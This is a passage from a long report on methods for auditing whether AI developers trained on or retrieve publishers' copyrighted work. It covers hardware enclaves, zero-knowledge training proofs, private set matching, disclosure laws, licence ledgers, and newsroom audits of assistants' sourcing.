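*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges several ways the pilot fell short of its design. Google found it too difficult to run Gemini using only operations from public libraries, so the enclave still contained some proprietary code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys. And the pilot relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

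Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the customer, which is easier to assume when the cloud company isn't also being audited. AVERI and Google were cooperating, and Google had little reason to cheat in a trial meant to build trust in its benchmark results. But a newspaper suing Google would have reason to ask for another company's cloud and an independent check of the attestation. The procedure allows either side to host, but moving Gemini's software to a competitor's machines might be another large engineering job.

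The hardware could fail too. Researchers have repeatedly extracted data from processor enclaves, for instance by timing operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers enclaves for inspections between states, describes it as unclear how well current ones would withstand a determined attacker and suggests that new chips may be necessary. Attackers have less reason to target a publisher's archive than a state secret, but the developer in a licensing dispute may control the building where the machine is kept.

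These doubts can go into the exposure formula. Suppose the auditor estimates a 1 percent chance that the prompts leak from the enclave, and a 50 percent chance that the developer trains on them if they do. Then q is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. For 200 passages of 150 tokens that the developer may or may not already have (p = 0.5), the exposure is 30,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 75 tokens. Sending the same passages under a good contract, with q at 3 percent, would give an exposure of 450 tokens. These probabilities are invented, as before. An auditor who thinks the unread code is a serious risk might find the enclave no better than the contract.

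### How much slower an enclave is

*Double Blind Evals* puts the computing overhead below 5 percent, a figure taken from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chips, rather than measured in the pilot. Independent estimates vary with the set-up. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured an overhead of less than 7 percent for most ordinary queries on the same generation of chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which used the same combination of Nvidia chip and Intel memory protection as the pilot, found that users waited 21 to 30 percent longer for answers.

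Much of the difference seems to come from software. Calculation inside the graphics chip runs at nearly full speed, but the enclave has to encrypt data passing between that chip and the main processor, which slows programs that transfer data often. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a performance loss of 1 to 3 percent on newer chips with careful configuration and 30 to 40 percent with standard software.

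Even the worst of these slowdowns hardly matters for an audit. At a 40 percent loss of speed, a test that takes an hour on an ordinary machine would take about an hour and 40 minutes. The main obstacle is getting two organisations to agree. *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and the 2024 rehearsal had already suggested this.

### Getting probabilities out without giving the model away

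Neither pilot looked for copyrighted text, so the case for using enclaves in licensing audits is an inference from safety testing. A licensing audit would need several things the pilots did not have to provide.

One requirement is access to token probabilities. AVERI could grade Gemini's written answers, but ranking a marker or comparing against held-out text requires the model's loss on text that the auditor supplies. Providing this is technically easy because the model already calculates the probabilities. Pour Demain's test went much further, copying out the internal signals that GLM-5.1 produced as it ran. The developer may still object, because detailed outputs can help an outsider imitate a model or learn about its design.

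As a compromise, the approved code can do the statistics inside the enclave and release only the conclusion. For a marker test, the publisher would upload its 1,000 random strings, and the code would release the rank of the published one, which reveals almost nothing about the weights. The developer wouldn't see the strings, so the publisher could reuse the 999 unpublished ones, which it would have to replace after an ordinary audit. The same approach would suit the scientific-paper comparison that needed more than 800,000 tokens of held-out text. The publisher could upload all of that text and receive a p-value for each suspect paper.

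Releasing so little makes mistakes hard to spot. If a formatting error gave every suspect paper an artificially low loss, the auditor would see only a set of low p-values. A sensible precaution would be to run the same code first on public text, with every probability visible to both sides, and to include some papers that resemble the suspect ones but that the developer certainly couldn't have used.

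*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface of this kind for safety work, with controls on what leaves the enclave. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested. Licensing audits would need only a small part of the interface.

The developer also needs protection, since it can't see the test. A publisher could tilt the result by choosing rough drafts as the baseline, because they would have a higher loss than finished articles whatever the developer had trained on. *TRUCE* suggests a remedy for benchmarks that should also work here. The owner first makes a cryptographic commitment to every item, which keeps the item hidden but prevents anyone from changing it later. A referee then picks 100 items at random and inspects them. If fewer than 95 percent of all the items were sound, the chance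 that all 100 would pass would be below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The enclave can then check that the items it tests are the ones the owner committed to.

The referee will have read 100 passages, and the developer will have read none. This check can't establish that the baseline is comparable, which remains a matter of judgement. Running a membership test in an enclave hides it from the developer but doesn't correct any flaws in the test.

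### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

A developer could load the enclave with a different model from the one it sells, such as an earlier version or a copy trained to stop reciting the works in question. The attestation report can include a hash of the weights, but this proves only that the enclave ran those weights. The Gemini pilot's published description does not link the model in the enclave to the one that answered the public.

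*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to confirm that the model serving the public is the one that was audited. After an audit, the enclave publishes a signed record linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The developer then serves the public from enclaves too, and each one checks that its model's hash matches the audited model's and stops if it doesn't. Users receive a signed statement with each answer.

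The prototype ran on CPUs because the cloud enclaves it used had no GPUs. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with about 200 for the same model on a GPU outside an enclave. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in the available memory. This is a concern for licensing audits because compression might weaken the faint signals that a membership test relies on. Newer GPUs with enclaves remove much of the speed problem.

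The greater difficulty is that the developer would have to run its whole public service this way. Some companies are moving toward this to protect customers' privacy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Anthropic has published design principles for a similar service, but an auditor can't assume that a consumer chatbot works this way.

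A cheaper check might be enough for many licensing disputes. The auditor could send a few hundred passages of out-of-copyright text to both the public API and the model in the enclave, then compare the answers or, where the API provides them, the probabilities. Large differences would be a reason to question the developer, though developers also change models for innocent reasons. A copy altered only on the disputed works could still pass.

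The other check is to have the developer record a hash of each model's weights with an independent body on the day of release. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer would give up very little by sharing it. If a publisher later obtained an audit, the enclave could confirm that it was running the model the public used in, say, March 2026. This matters more in licensing than in safety testing, because licensing claims are often about a model the developer has since withdrawn.

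An enclave of this kind also can't be used to test live search, because its security depends on the code having no network access, which an assistant needs to fetch web pages. Tests in the enclave can show whether a model was trained on a work, but not whether the assistant cites a licensed article correctly.

### Getting the developer to take part

All of this requires the developer to load its model and approve the test. Google had good reasons to do so for a safety benchmark, since a high score is more convincing if nobody can claim that the model had seen the questions. A developer facing a licensing audit has less to gain. A positive result gives the rights holder evidence against the developer, and even a negative result takes weeks of its lawyers' and engineers' time to clear it of something the rights holder might never have been able to prove.

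Recent laws don't change this much. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits each year, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that these cover compliance with the state's safety law, which is about catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for outside evaluation as part of safety. Even for safety audits, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. These laws may still help rights holders indirectly, because a developer that has built an enclave and trained its staff for yearly safety audits can use the same enclave for a licensing test at much less than the cost of the first audit.

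A rights holder can best negotiate for testing before it signs a licence. A contract that limits training to articles published before a certain date could provide for one enclave test of each new model, using markers that the publisher planted in later articles. The contract would have to specify who hosts the enclave, who pays, what number the test produces and who may see it. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a rule for safety audits under which "auditees can pay but not select" the auditor. That rule would work here too, since a small publisher could hardly afford the lawyers otherwise.

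Without a contract, the rights holder probably has to go to court. The developer might then propose an enclave as a less intrusive alternative to handing its weights to the other side's expert. But a judge who can order the developer to set up an enclave can also order it to produce its training records, and a list of the files it used would show more directly than any test of the model whether it trained on the rights holder's work.

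## Checking training records instead of querying the model

An audit of training records needs no prompts, so the developer gains no test questions or failure reports. But unlike an auditor who tests the model and sees its answers, one who reads a list of files has to trust the developer not to have left any out.

### Proving what a model was trained on

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system that replaces this trust with cryptography. It uses commitments, such as hashes, which fix the data without revealing it, and zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof is a small file showing that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs.

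An audit works as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to every item in its training data.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the items, so that the developer can't choose an order that plants hidden behaviour in the model.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model. For each step, it produces a proof that w′ = G(x, w), where w is the old weights, x is the batch of training items, G is the agreed training rule and w′ is the new weights.
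4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. The auditor sends a question in the form of a function F. The developer runs F on the committed data and weights, then publishes the answer with a proof that it did so.

Every step has to follow from the previous one, so the developer can't secretly add an uncommitted book halfway through. An ordinary list of files doesn't guarantee this.

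In the copyright audit, F reduced each training image to a set of numerical features and checked that none resembled the features of the rights holder's image. This cost $108 in cloud computing for 1,020 photographs of flowers, or about ten cents an image. Proving the training itself costs at least another $282 for a model within 1 percent of normal accuracy. At the highest precision, proving one training step on one image took 328 seconds, and checking the proof took 10 milliseconds.

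The models were much smaller than the ones behind chatbots. The largest, an image classifier, had about 3.5 million weights, while a language model with seven billion has 2,000 times as many.

The proof also does not cover anything that happened before its starting point. In the image experiments the researchers fine-tuned existing models, so an audit could not have shown what data those models' original makers had used. Nor does ZKAudit check how the committed data was produced. If a developer has a program summarise a novel and then trains on the summary, the proof will be valid even though the novel does not appear in the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that a full audit needs other methods to check where the data came from and how the developer processed it.

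### Attempts at a larger scale

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced proofs of training for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The training used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. Proving one step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds on a single graphics chip, and computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At the slowest of these rates, proving fine-tuning on 1,000 examples would take about nine days. That might be acceptable if a publisher had licensed its archive for general training but not for fine-tuning a rival news product.

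Proving pre-training would take far more computation. If each proof covered 4,096 tokens, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.7 billion proofs. At 249 seconds each, they would take roughly 29,000 years on one chip, or about three years on 10,000 chips. Even this estimate is too low, because it leaves out the commitments and is based on LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call proving the full training of such models "prohibitively expensive".

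Other recent systems prove narrower claims. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answer to a dataset that an authority, such as a hospital, has authenticated. A developer could use this to show that it trained on a licensed archive, but not that it trained on nothing else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) includes the licence of each data source in the commitments, which is closer to what a publisher needs. However, the paper's long, unrelated passages about Wi-Fi sensing are a reason to treat its results with caution.

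Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a model's loss instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then sends some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. By adding up timings for the separate parts of the calculation, the researchers estimate that a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't show which data the developer used, and the developer sees the auditor's text. But the method would suit a publisher that had planted a marker, because the publisher could send its 1,000 random strings and none of its articles, and the developer couldn't misreport the losses.

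A licence could already require the part of ZKAudit that takes little computation. The developer would hash its training files when training begins and deposit the hashes with an independent body. In a later dispute, an expert could check the files the developer produced against those hashes. This would stop the developer from quietly removing a file afterwards, but it wouldn't show that the developer had listed everything in the first place.

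An expert who also had copies of the model saved during training could check the records against those copies. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a model fits its training data unusually well for a short time after seeing it. If, according to the records, the model trained on an archive in March, the copy saved just afterwards should fit that archive unusually well.

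### Asking about a work without revealing it

ZKAudit protects the developer's secrets better than the rights holder's. In the copyright audit, the developer runs F on inputs that include the rights holder's image. This does little harm if the image is already public, but a novelist asking about an unpublished manuscript would have to give the developer the manuscript, or at least a detailed numerical description of it.

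Sending hashes instead of the text solves much of this problem. Both sides convert their texts to lowercase, remove punctuation, cut the texts into blocks of, say, 50 tokens, and hash each block. Identical blocks have identical hashes. A developer can't turn a hash back into 50 tokens of prose it has never seen, so it gains no new text. But it can recognise the hash of a block it already has, so a hostile developer would learn which works the owner was asking about and could delete them from its records before answering.

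Private set intersection prevents this too. It lets two parties find the items that their lists have in common without seeing the rest of each other's lists. In one standard version, the publisher turns each block x into a number H(x), raises it to a secret power a and sends the result. The developer raises what it receives to its own secret power b and sends it back. The developer also sends each of its own blocks y as H(y)ᵇ, which the publisher raises to the power a. The order of the two powers makes no difference:

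(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ

A block on both lists therefore produces the same final number. The arithmetic makes it infeasible to work out a or b from the numbers exchanged. The publisher learns which of its blocks the developer has, and the developer learns only how many blocks the publisher sent.

The amounts of data are large but manageable. A 15-trillion-token corpus cut into consecutive 50-token blocks gives 300 billion items, or about 9.6 terabytes at 32 bytes each. The publisher doesn't know where the developer's cuts fall, so it has to submit every run of 50 tokens in each passage. A 150-token passage has 101 of these, so 200 passages would give 20,200 items. If the developer had copied a passage in full, at least two blocks in the developer's records would match.

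This method fails when a text has been lightly edited. If someone changes one token in every 40, no run of 50 tokens will match, even though any reader would still recognise the text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows how much exact matching can miss. The researchers removed everything from a model's training data that shared a long enough run of words with certain texts, then trained the model again. It could still complete some of those texts word for word.

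So a developer could pass a private matching test and still have a model that reproduces the work. The result also means that a long match in a continuation test doesn't prove that the training data contained the passage itself. The model may have learned it from a set of close variants in that data.

Fuzzy private matching, such as the method in *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026), allows for small differences but can't match texts by meaning. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) points out this limitation and proposes a way to match by meaning. Doing so would catch a paraphrased novel, but it would also match two reporters' independent stories about the same fire. Copyright protects a news story's wording, not its facts, so someone would still have to read the matches.

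Private matching also doesn't stop a developer from leaving its pirated books off the list. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses cryptographic receipts to tie a model to its training data and runs audits by secure multi-party computation. In principle, this could compare a secret manuscript with a secret dataset and detect any substitution, but that kind of computation is very slow for large language models.

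### Asking developers to report overlap

Similarly, benchmark researchers want to know how much of a public test was in a model's training data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask developers to check this themselves. A developer that publishes a score on a public test would search its training data for the test questions, then publish its method and a figure for the overlap. Other people would not see the training data unless the developer also released it.

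Researchers checked the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found that nine came with enough information about test data contamination. Four of the nine had openly available training data, and the developers of the other five had published their methods and results. The researchers did not judge how good the methods were. They counted GPT-4 among the nine, for instance, although OpenAI had at first reported no contamination in its score on a set of coding problems. Outsiders later found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

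A publisher could ask for the same kind of report on its archive. A developer that has licensed the archive already has the text needed for the search, so this is an easy way to check, for example, that a model was trained only on articles from before an agreed date. The contract should specify the search method, because a developer that chooses its own can lower the reported figure by counting only very long matches. If the developer has never licensed a work, the publisher would have to supply the text or its hashes, and would have no way to check the result.

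### Inspecting training data under a court order

Courts can make a developer open its training data to the other side's experts. In September 2024, OpenAI and the authors suing it in California agreed that the company would put the data on a secured computer with no internet connection, in a secured room. The authors' lawyers and experts could search it and take notes, but they couldn't bring recording devices or copy training text into their notes.

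An expert who finds a novel in the training files doesn't need statistics to show that the developer had it. Records can also show how the developer got a book, which no test of a model can do. The lawyers in the Anthropic settlement compiled their list of titles from records of the pirate-library copies the company had downloaded, not by testing Claude. But only someone with an active lawsuit can demand this access, and the parties may argue for months about which datasets it covers. A licence with a right of inspection can provide access sooner.

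The rights holder's searches can be stored on the developer's machines. In November 2024, lawyers for the Times and other newspapers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the results stored on one of the machines used for the search. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names that would have shown where it had used the articles. OpenAI denied that any evidence was lost and blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested. An inspection agreement should therefore let the rights holder keep its own copy of the results and forbid the developer from reading the searches.

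Gaps in the records can help the rights holder. OpenAI deleted two datasets of books before authors sued it, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. If a company destroys electronic evidence to keep it from its opponent, an American judge can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable. Without proof of that intent, the remedies are weaker, and a developer that never kept good records may face few consequences.

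### Disclosure laws and bills

Disclosure laws give information to people who can't afford a lawsuit, but the two already in force require much less detail than a court inspection provides. The table compares them with two American bills.

| Measure | Who can use it | What it can show | If the records are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary (in force) | Anyone can read it; the European Commission enforces it | Main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites | The Commission can demand corrections and impose fines |
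| California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act (in force) | Anyone can read the disclosures | Data sources and whether they include copyrighted material | Possible claims under unfair competition law |
| California's AB 412 (bill) | Owners of registered copyrights | Whether a developer used a particular registered work | As introduced, the owner could sue |
| Federal TRAIN Act (bill) | Copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer used their work | Copies of the works used, or records that identify them | If the developer ignores the subpoena, courts presume that it copied the work |

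The European Commission published its template for the summary in July 2025. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the website domains they scraped, by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. The list may well include a national newspaper's domain but almost certainly not a poet's personal site. Developers also have to state whether they trained on users' prompts. A "no" doesn't prove that q, the chance that audit prompts enter training, is zero, but the auditor can hold the developer to that public statement.

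California's act requires disclosures in 12 categories, as Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) explain in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*. It also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model. The company that built the original model must make its own disclosure, which partly fills the gap left by a proof of fine-tuning.

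AB 412 would go further and cover individual works. Legislators postponed it in July 2025 and made it a two-year bill, according to Mullin's *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (2025). It was before a state senate committee again in spring 2026. The session ended on 30 September, the governor's signing deadline, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If the bill had not become law by then, its supporters would have to introduce a new one, so a rights holder should check its status before relying on it.

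The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let a copyright owner get a subpoena from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit. Its presumption of copying deals with missing records better than the other three measures do, because a developer would gain nothing by refusing to answer. A developer with good records could still rebut the presumption. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

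### The objection that lists of works are unworkable

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes AB 412 as practically impossible to obey. Joe Mullin of the EFF explains why in a June 2026 article on Techdirt's *ab 412* page. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works for developers to check their data against. Some owners register a work without depositing a public copy, as software companies do with secret code. Images on the open web may have registered copyrights or be free to use, and often nothing on the page shows which. Mullin adds that only the largest companies could afford to try to comply, so the law would entrench them.

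Supporters of the bill, including its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argue that artists and writers can't enforce their rights if they can't find out whose work a developer used. That shows why a list would be useful, but not that a developer could make one. A better answer to Mullin is that the owner can identify the work. If an author sends a registration number and hashes of the book, the developer only has to search its own data and doesn't need a national list of works. The five developers that published overlap figures had already searched their own data for benchmark questions.

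Mullin is probably right about a duty to identify every registered work in advance, but his objection has much less force against a duty to answer requests. Answering them would still burden a small developer more, although it could prepare its hashes once and use them for every request. These checks also wouldn't catch rewritten copies, so a developer could honestly reply that it had found nothing, and the author might be wrong to conclude that the work wasn't used.

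### Licence ledgers

A licence ledger records permissions as companies obtain them, so that nobody has to reconstruct them years later. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) describes a design for one. An AI company asks a broker for a licence to an article and receives a signed token that states the terms, including whether the company may train on the article. The publisher's server checks the token, delivers the article and records a hash of what it sent. The broker records the transaction in a ledger where it can add entries but not change existing ones.

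To let outsiders check this, the broker hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, which it signs and publishes. Any change to an old entry would change this final hash. To confirm that a transaction is in the ledger, an auditor needs only the hashes that connect it to the final hash. For a ledger of a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

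An entry proves that the broker recorded a licence and that nobody has altered the record since, but not that the company kept to the terms. A company could fetch an article with a token that forbids training, copy the text into a training set without logging it, and log every other step correctly. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge this and leave enforcement to contracts.

Everyone also has to trust the broker, which by default checks only 5 percent of deliveries to see that publishers sent what they reported. A publisher that misreported 20 deliveries would have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of avoiding detection on all of them. The system is still a design, with speed targets but no measurements.

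A ledger could show whether a private licence covers a work, which no test of a model can do. An entry that permits training would clear the developer in minutes. A missing entry would be evidence against the developer only if every licence for that work had to be recorded in the same ledger.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data to commercial developers and verify that those who signed up had used no other data. For large models, that verification would require the same heavy computation as proving how they were trained.

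## Auditing how assistants retrieve and cite licensed work

When a reader asks about this morning's news, an assistant searches the web or a stored index, fetches a few pages and passes them to the model along with the question. An auditor can't observe this process in training records, but can trigger it by asking "Why did the port close yesterday?" The question contains none of the publisher's text, and the assistant gets the article from the publisher's site.

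This kind of audit exposes licensed work to the developer through the crawler as well as the prompt. Even a short question can put a whole article into the developer's records. Chen and colleagues consider a service that logs each retrieved document with the user's question, the answer and any rating. They point out that a developer has a practical reason to train on the document too, because doing so helps teach the model to base answers on its sources. If a publisher lifts its crawler blocks for the test, the developer's crawlers can also copy pages unrelated to the questions.

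In the exposure formula, N must therefore include every protected token that a crawler copies because of the audit. If a broadcaster opens an archive of 100,000 600-token articles and one developer's crawler copies 1 percent of them, N is 1,000 × 600 = 600,000 tokens. With a 10 percent chance that the text enters training and a 50 percent chance that the developer already had it, the exposure is 600,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 30,000 tokens. That is 20 times the exposure from pasting 200 short passages into a chat. These inputs are invented, and 10 percent may be much too low for a crawler that collects pages specifically for training.

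### The BBC and EBU study

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits of this kind and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on their default settings. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each began with a request like "Use NPR sources where possible", to test how the assistants handled the broadcasters' own journalism.

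The broadcasters saved the answers and removed the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated the answers. The main results cover 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The journalists counted a problem as significant if it had a material effect, for example if an error could mislead a reader.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
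| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing problems included missing sources and links to pages that didn't support the claim. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a Radio France satire programme as fact and linked to a Telegraph video instead of the programme. A publisher whose licence requires accurate credit would want to catch this kind of misattribution.

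The study measured the quality of answers, not compliance with licences, and its figures describe products from mid-2025. In a smaller first round, which the BBC published in February 2025, 51 percent of answers about BBC content had a significant problem, compared with 37 percent in the later study. Developers may have learned from the first report, but they also changed their products between the rounds, and the study doesn't try to separate the two explanations.

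### What the broadcasters could have given away

Many of the broadcasters normally block AI crawlers. According to the study's methodology, they removed the blocks before generating the answers and restored them afterwards. The methodology does not list the crawlers they let in. If a broadcaster let in crawlers that collect training data, those crawlers had more than two weeks to copy whatever they could reach, including articles unrelated to the 30 questions.

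Restoring a block on a crawler doesn't remove the copies it has already made. Anthropic tells site owners that blocking its training crawler signals that a site's "future materials" should be excluded from its training data. That wording doesn't cover pages collected before the block.

The prompts revealed much less. Consumer apps often allow training on chats by default, but the prompts contained no articles. The journalists also rated saved copies of the answers, so they didn't need to type corrections into the chats.

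The project then published the corrections openly. Its *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists 38 ways an assistant can fail on news questions, with definitions, real examples and checklists of "what good looks like". In one example, Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members, citing a CBC article from 2023. The toolkit corrects the number to 32 and notes that Sweden joined in 2024. A developer could use each example, with its correct answer, as a test question or for training.

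The broadcasters meant to help developers, and the toolkit lists technology companies among its intended readers. Whether a rights holder should see such help as a drawback depends on what it wants from the developer. The study did not investigate whether any developer trained on the questions, the toolkit or the unblocked pages, and it contains no evidence that any did.

Most licensing audits don't require lifting blocks. If a publisher wants to know whether an assistant respects a block, the block has to stay in place, and a developer with a retrieval licence should already have access. Lifting blocks makes sense mainly for a publisher that wants to know how an assistant it currently excludes would treat its work, perhaps before deciding whether to license it.

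### McGill's audit of Canadian journalism

In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University tested how models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI use publishers' work, querying them through the companies' APIs on 27 and 28 February 2026. They first turned web search off and asked about 2,267 Canadian news stories from the previous two years. The models showed at least partial knowledge in 74 percent of answers about stories from before their training cutoffs, and 92 percent of those answers gave no source. Accuracy fell sharply for later stories, which suggests that the knowledge came from training, but the training text could have been wire reports or Wikipedia rather than the newspapers' own articles.

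The researchers then turned search on and asked each of four models about 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven outlets. They asked three questions about each article: a general one on the topic, one that mentioned specific facts from the article, and one that named the outlet. They asked each question with and without "Please cite your sources", for a total of 140 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 3,360 queries.

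When the question was general and didn't ask for sources, between 54 percent (ChatGPT) and 81 percent (Gemini) of answers covered some of the article's distinctive reporting. Most of these answers paraphrased part of the story, and only 1.6 percent of all answers to such questions reproduced passages word for word. About half the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74 to 97 percent of answers. An auditor who writes the publisher's name into every prompt, as the BBC and EBU study did, may therefore overestimate how often ordinary users see the publisher credited.

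The answers covered 64 percent of the paywalled articles and 70 percent of the free ones. Some answers cited paywalled URLs directly and copied long passages. Bridgman and Owen could not tell whether the search tools had got through the paywalls, used stored copies or found the text elsewhere.

Because consumer apps can behave differently from APIs, the researchers also checked five of the 140 articles by hand in the ChatGPT and Claude apps. Neither app reproduced the distinctive reporting in the two paywalled articles tested, but two articles are too few to show that the apps behave better than the APIs.

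Grading the answers probably exposed more text than asking the questions did. To judge whether an answer covered an article, the researchers sent the full article to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with each answer. Each article had 24 answers, so OpenAI received all 140 articles at least 24 times, including 80 from paywalled outlets. OpenAI doesn't train on API data by default, which lowers the risk, but a publisher auditing its own archive might overlook the exposure from grading.

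An auditor could also avoid this problem by using only a privately run grader and having people check a sample. Bridgman and Owen graded everything a second time with an open-weight Qwen model on Canadian research computers. The two graders agreed fairly closely on how much of an article an answer reproduced, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The broadcasters' journalists also avoided the problem, but their grading took much more labour.

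### Detecting whether a retrieval system holds a work

When an assistant cites a page, the auditor can follow the link. Detecting use of a work is harder when the assistant doesn't credit it or searches a private database. Systems that retrieve documents and use them to generate answers are called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, and researchers have proposed several tests for whether a RAG system's database contains a given document.

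One way to test whether a system's database holds a document is to send part of it and see whether the system can continue it. In *S-RAG*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) send the first half of a text, then add the second half bit by bit, measuring the probability the system gives to selected next words. If the database holds the text, the system should retrieve it and give those words high probability. To recognize this pattern, the auditor builds a similar system with known contents and trains a classifier on its predictions.

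With a Llama 3 model, the test was right 94 percent of the time on medical conversations and 86 percent on travel posts. When the system reworded queries before searching, accuracy on the travel posts fell to 73 percent. The test also needs token probabilities, and the auditor may end up sending nearly the whole text.

Asking questions about a document reveals far less of it. *Five Queries Are Enough (2026)* describes a test that asks for precise facts found in the document. A system that has the document should answer correctly, and one that doesn't should refuse or make something up. The test would suit an exclusive interview, but if six newspapers covered a press conference, a system could answer correctly from any of the six reports.

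In *Ward*, Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024) measured how serious this problem is using databases of fictional articles, which no model could have seen in training. The databases included several independently written articles about each event. In one experiment, a simple test based on such questions gave a false positive every time.

Their own method marks the articles before publication. A language model rewrites each one while a secret rule labels a quarter of its vocabulary "green" at every step, and the model slightly favours green words. The auditor later asks ordinary questions about the articles and counts the green words in the answers. Ordinary text should contain about 25 percent. If the system drew on the marked articles, some of their wording should carry over and raise the count. The test statistic is

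z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens in all the answers together, G is how many are green, and γ is the expected share, here 0.25. A hundred answers of 400 tokens give T = 40,000, so the auditor expects 10,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 87. The researchers set the threshold at z = 4, which chance alone would exceed about once in 30,000 tests. Reaching it takes about 10,350 green tokens, or 25.9 percent. An increase of less than one percentage point is therefore enough, even if no single answer looks suspicious.

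The method made no errors in the main experiments, even with several articles about each event, and needed at most 80 marked articles. It still worked when the operator told the model not to repeat its sources. The questions must come from the unmarked originals, because questions based on the marked versions can carry green words into the answers and cause false accusations.

However, the databases held at most 3,000 articles, and the experiments didn't test a commercial assistant searching the open web, where a marked article might be one source among ten. The publisher also has to let a language model rewrite its articles. Jovanović and colleagues found little loss of quality, but an editor may still object, and direct quotations would have to stay unchanged. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) adds a second mark in the meaning of the text, meant to survive when the system rewords its sources.

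### Opening fewer pages, or writing pages for the test

A publisher that needs to lift a block can open only selected pages by listing them in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers where they may go. The broadcasters knew their 30 questions in advance and had confirmed having relevant coverage. If a broadcaster had opened three articles per question, or 90 articles of 600 tokens each, crawlers that obeyed the file could have copied 90 × 600 = 54,000 tokens instead of a whole archive.

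The drawback is that the publisher then decides what the assistant can find. Copilot's mistake about NATO came from using an old article when it should have used a newer one. A test that opened only current pages would have missed that problem. The assistant might also fail to find a few newly opened pages, which would look like a refusal to cite them.

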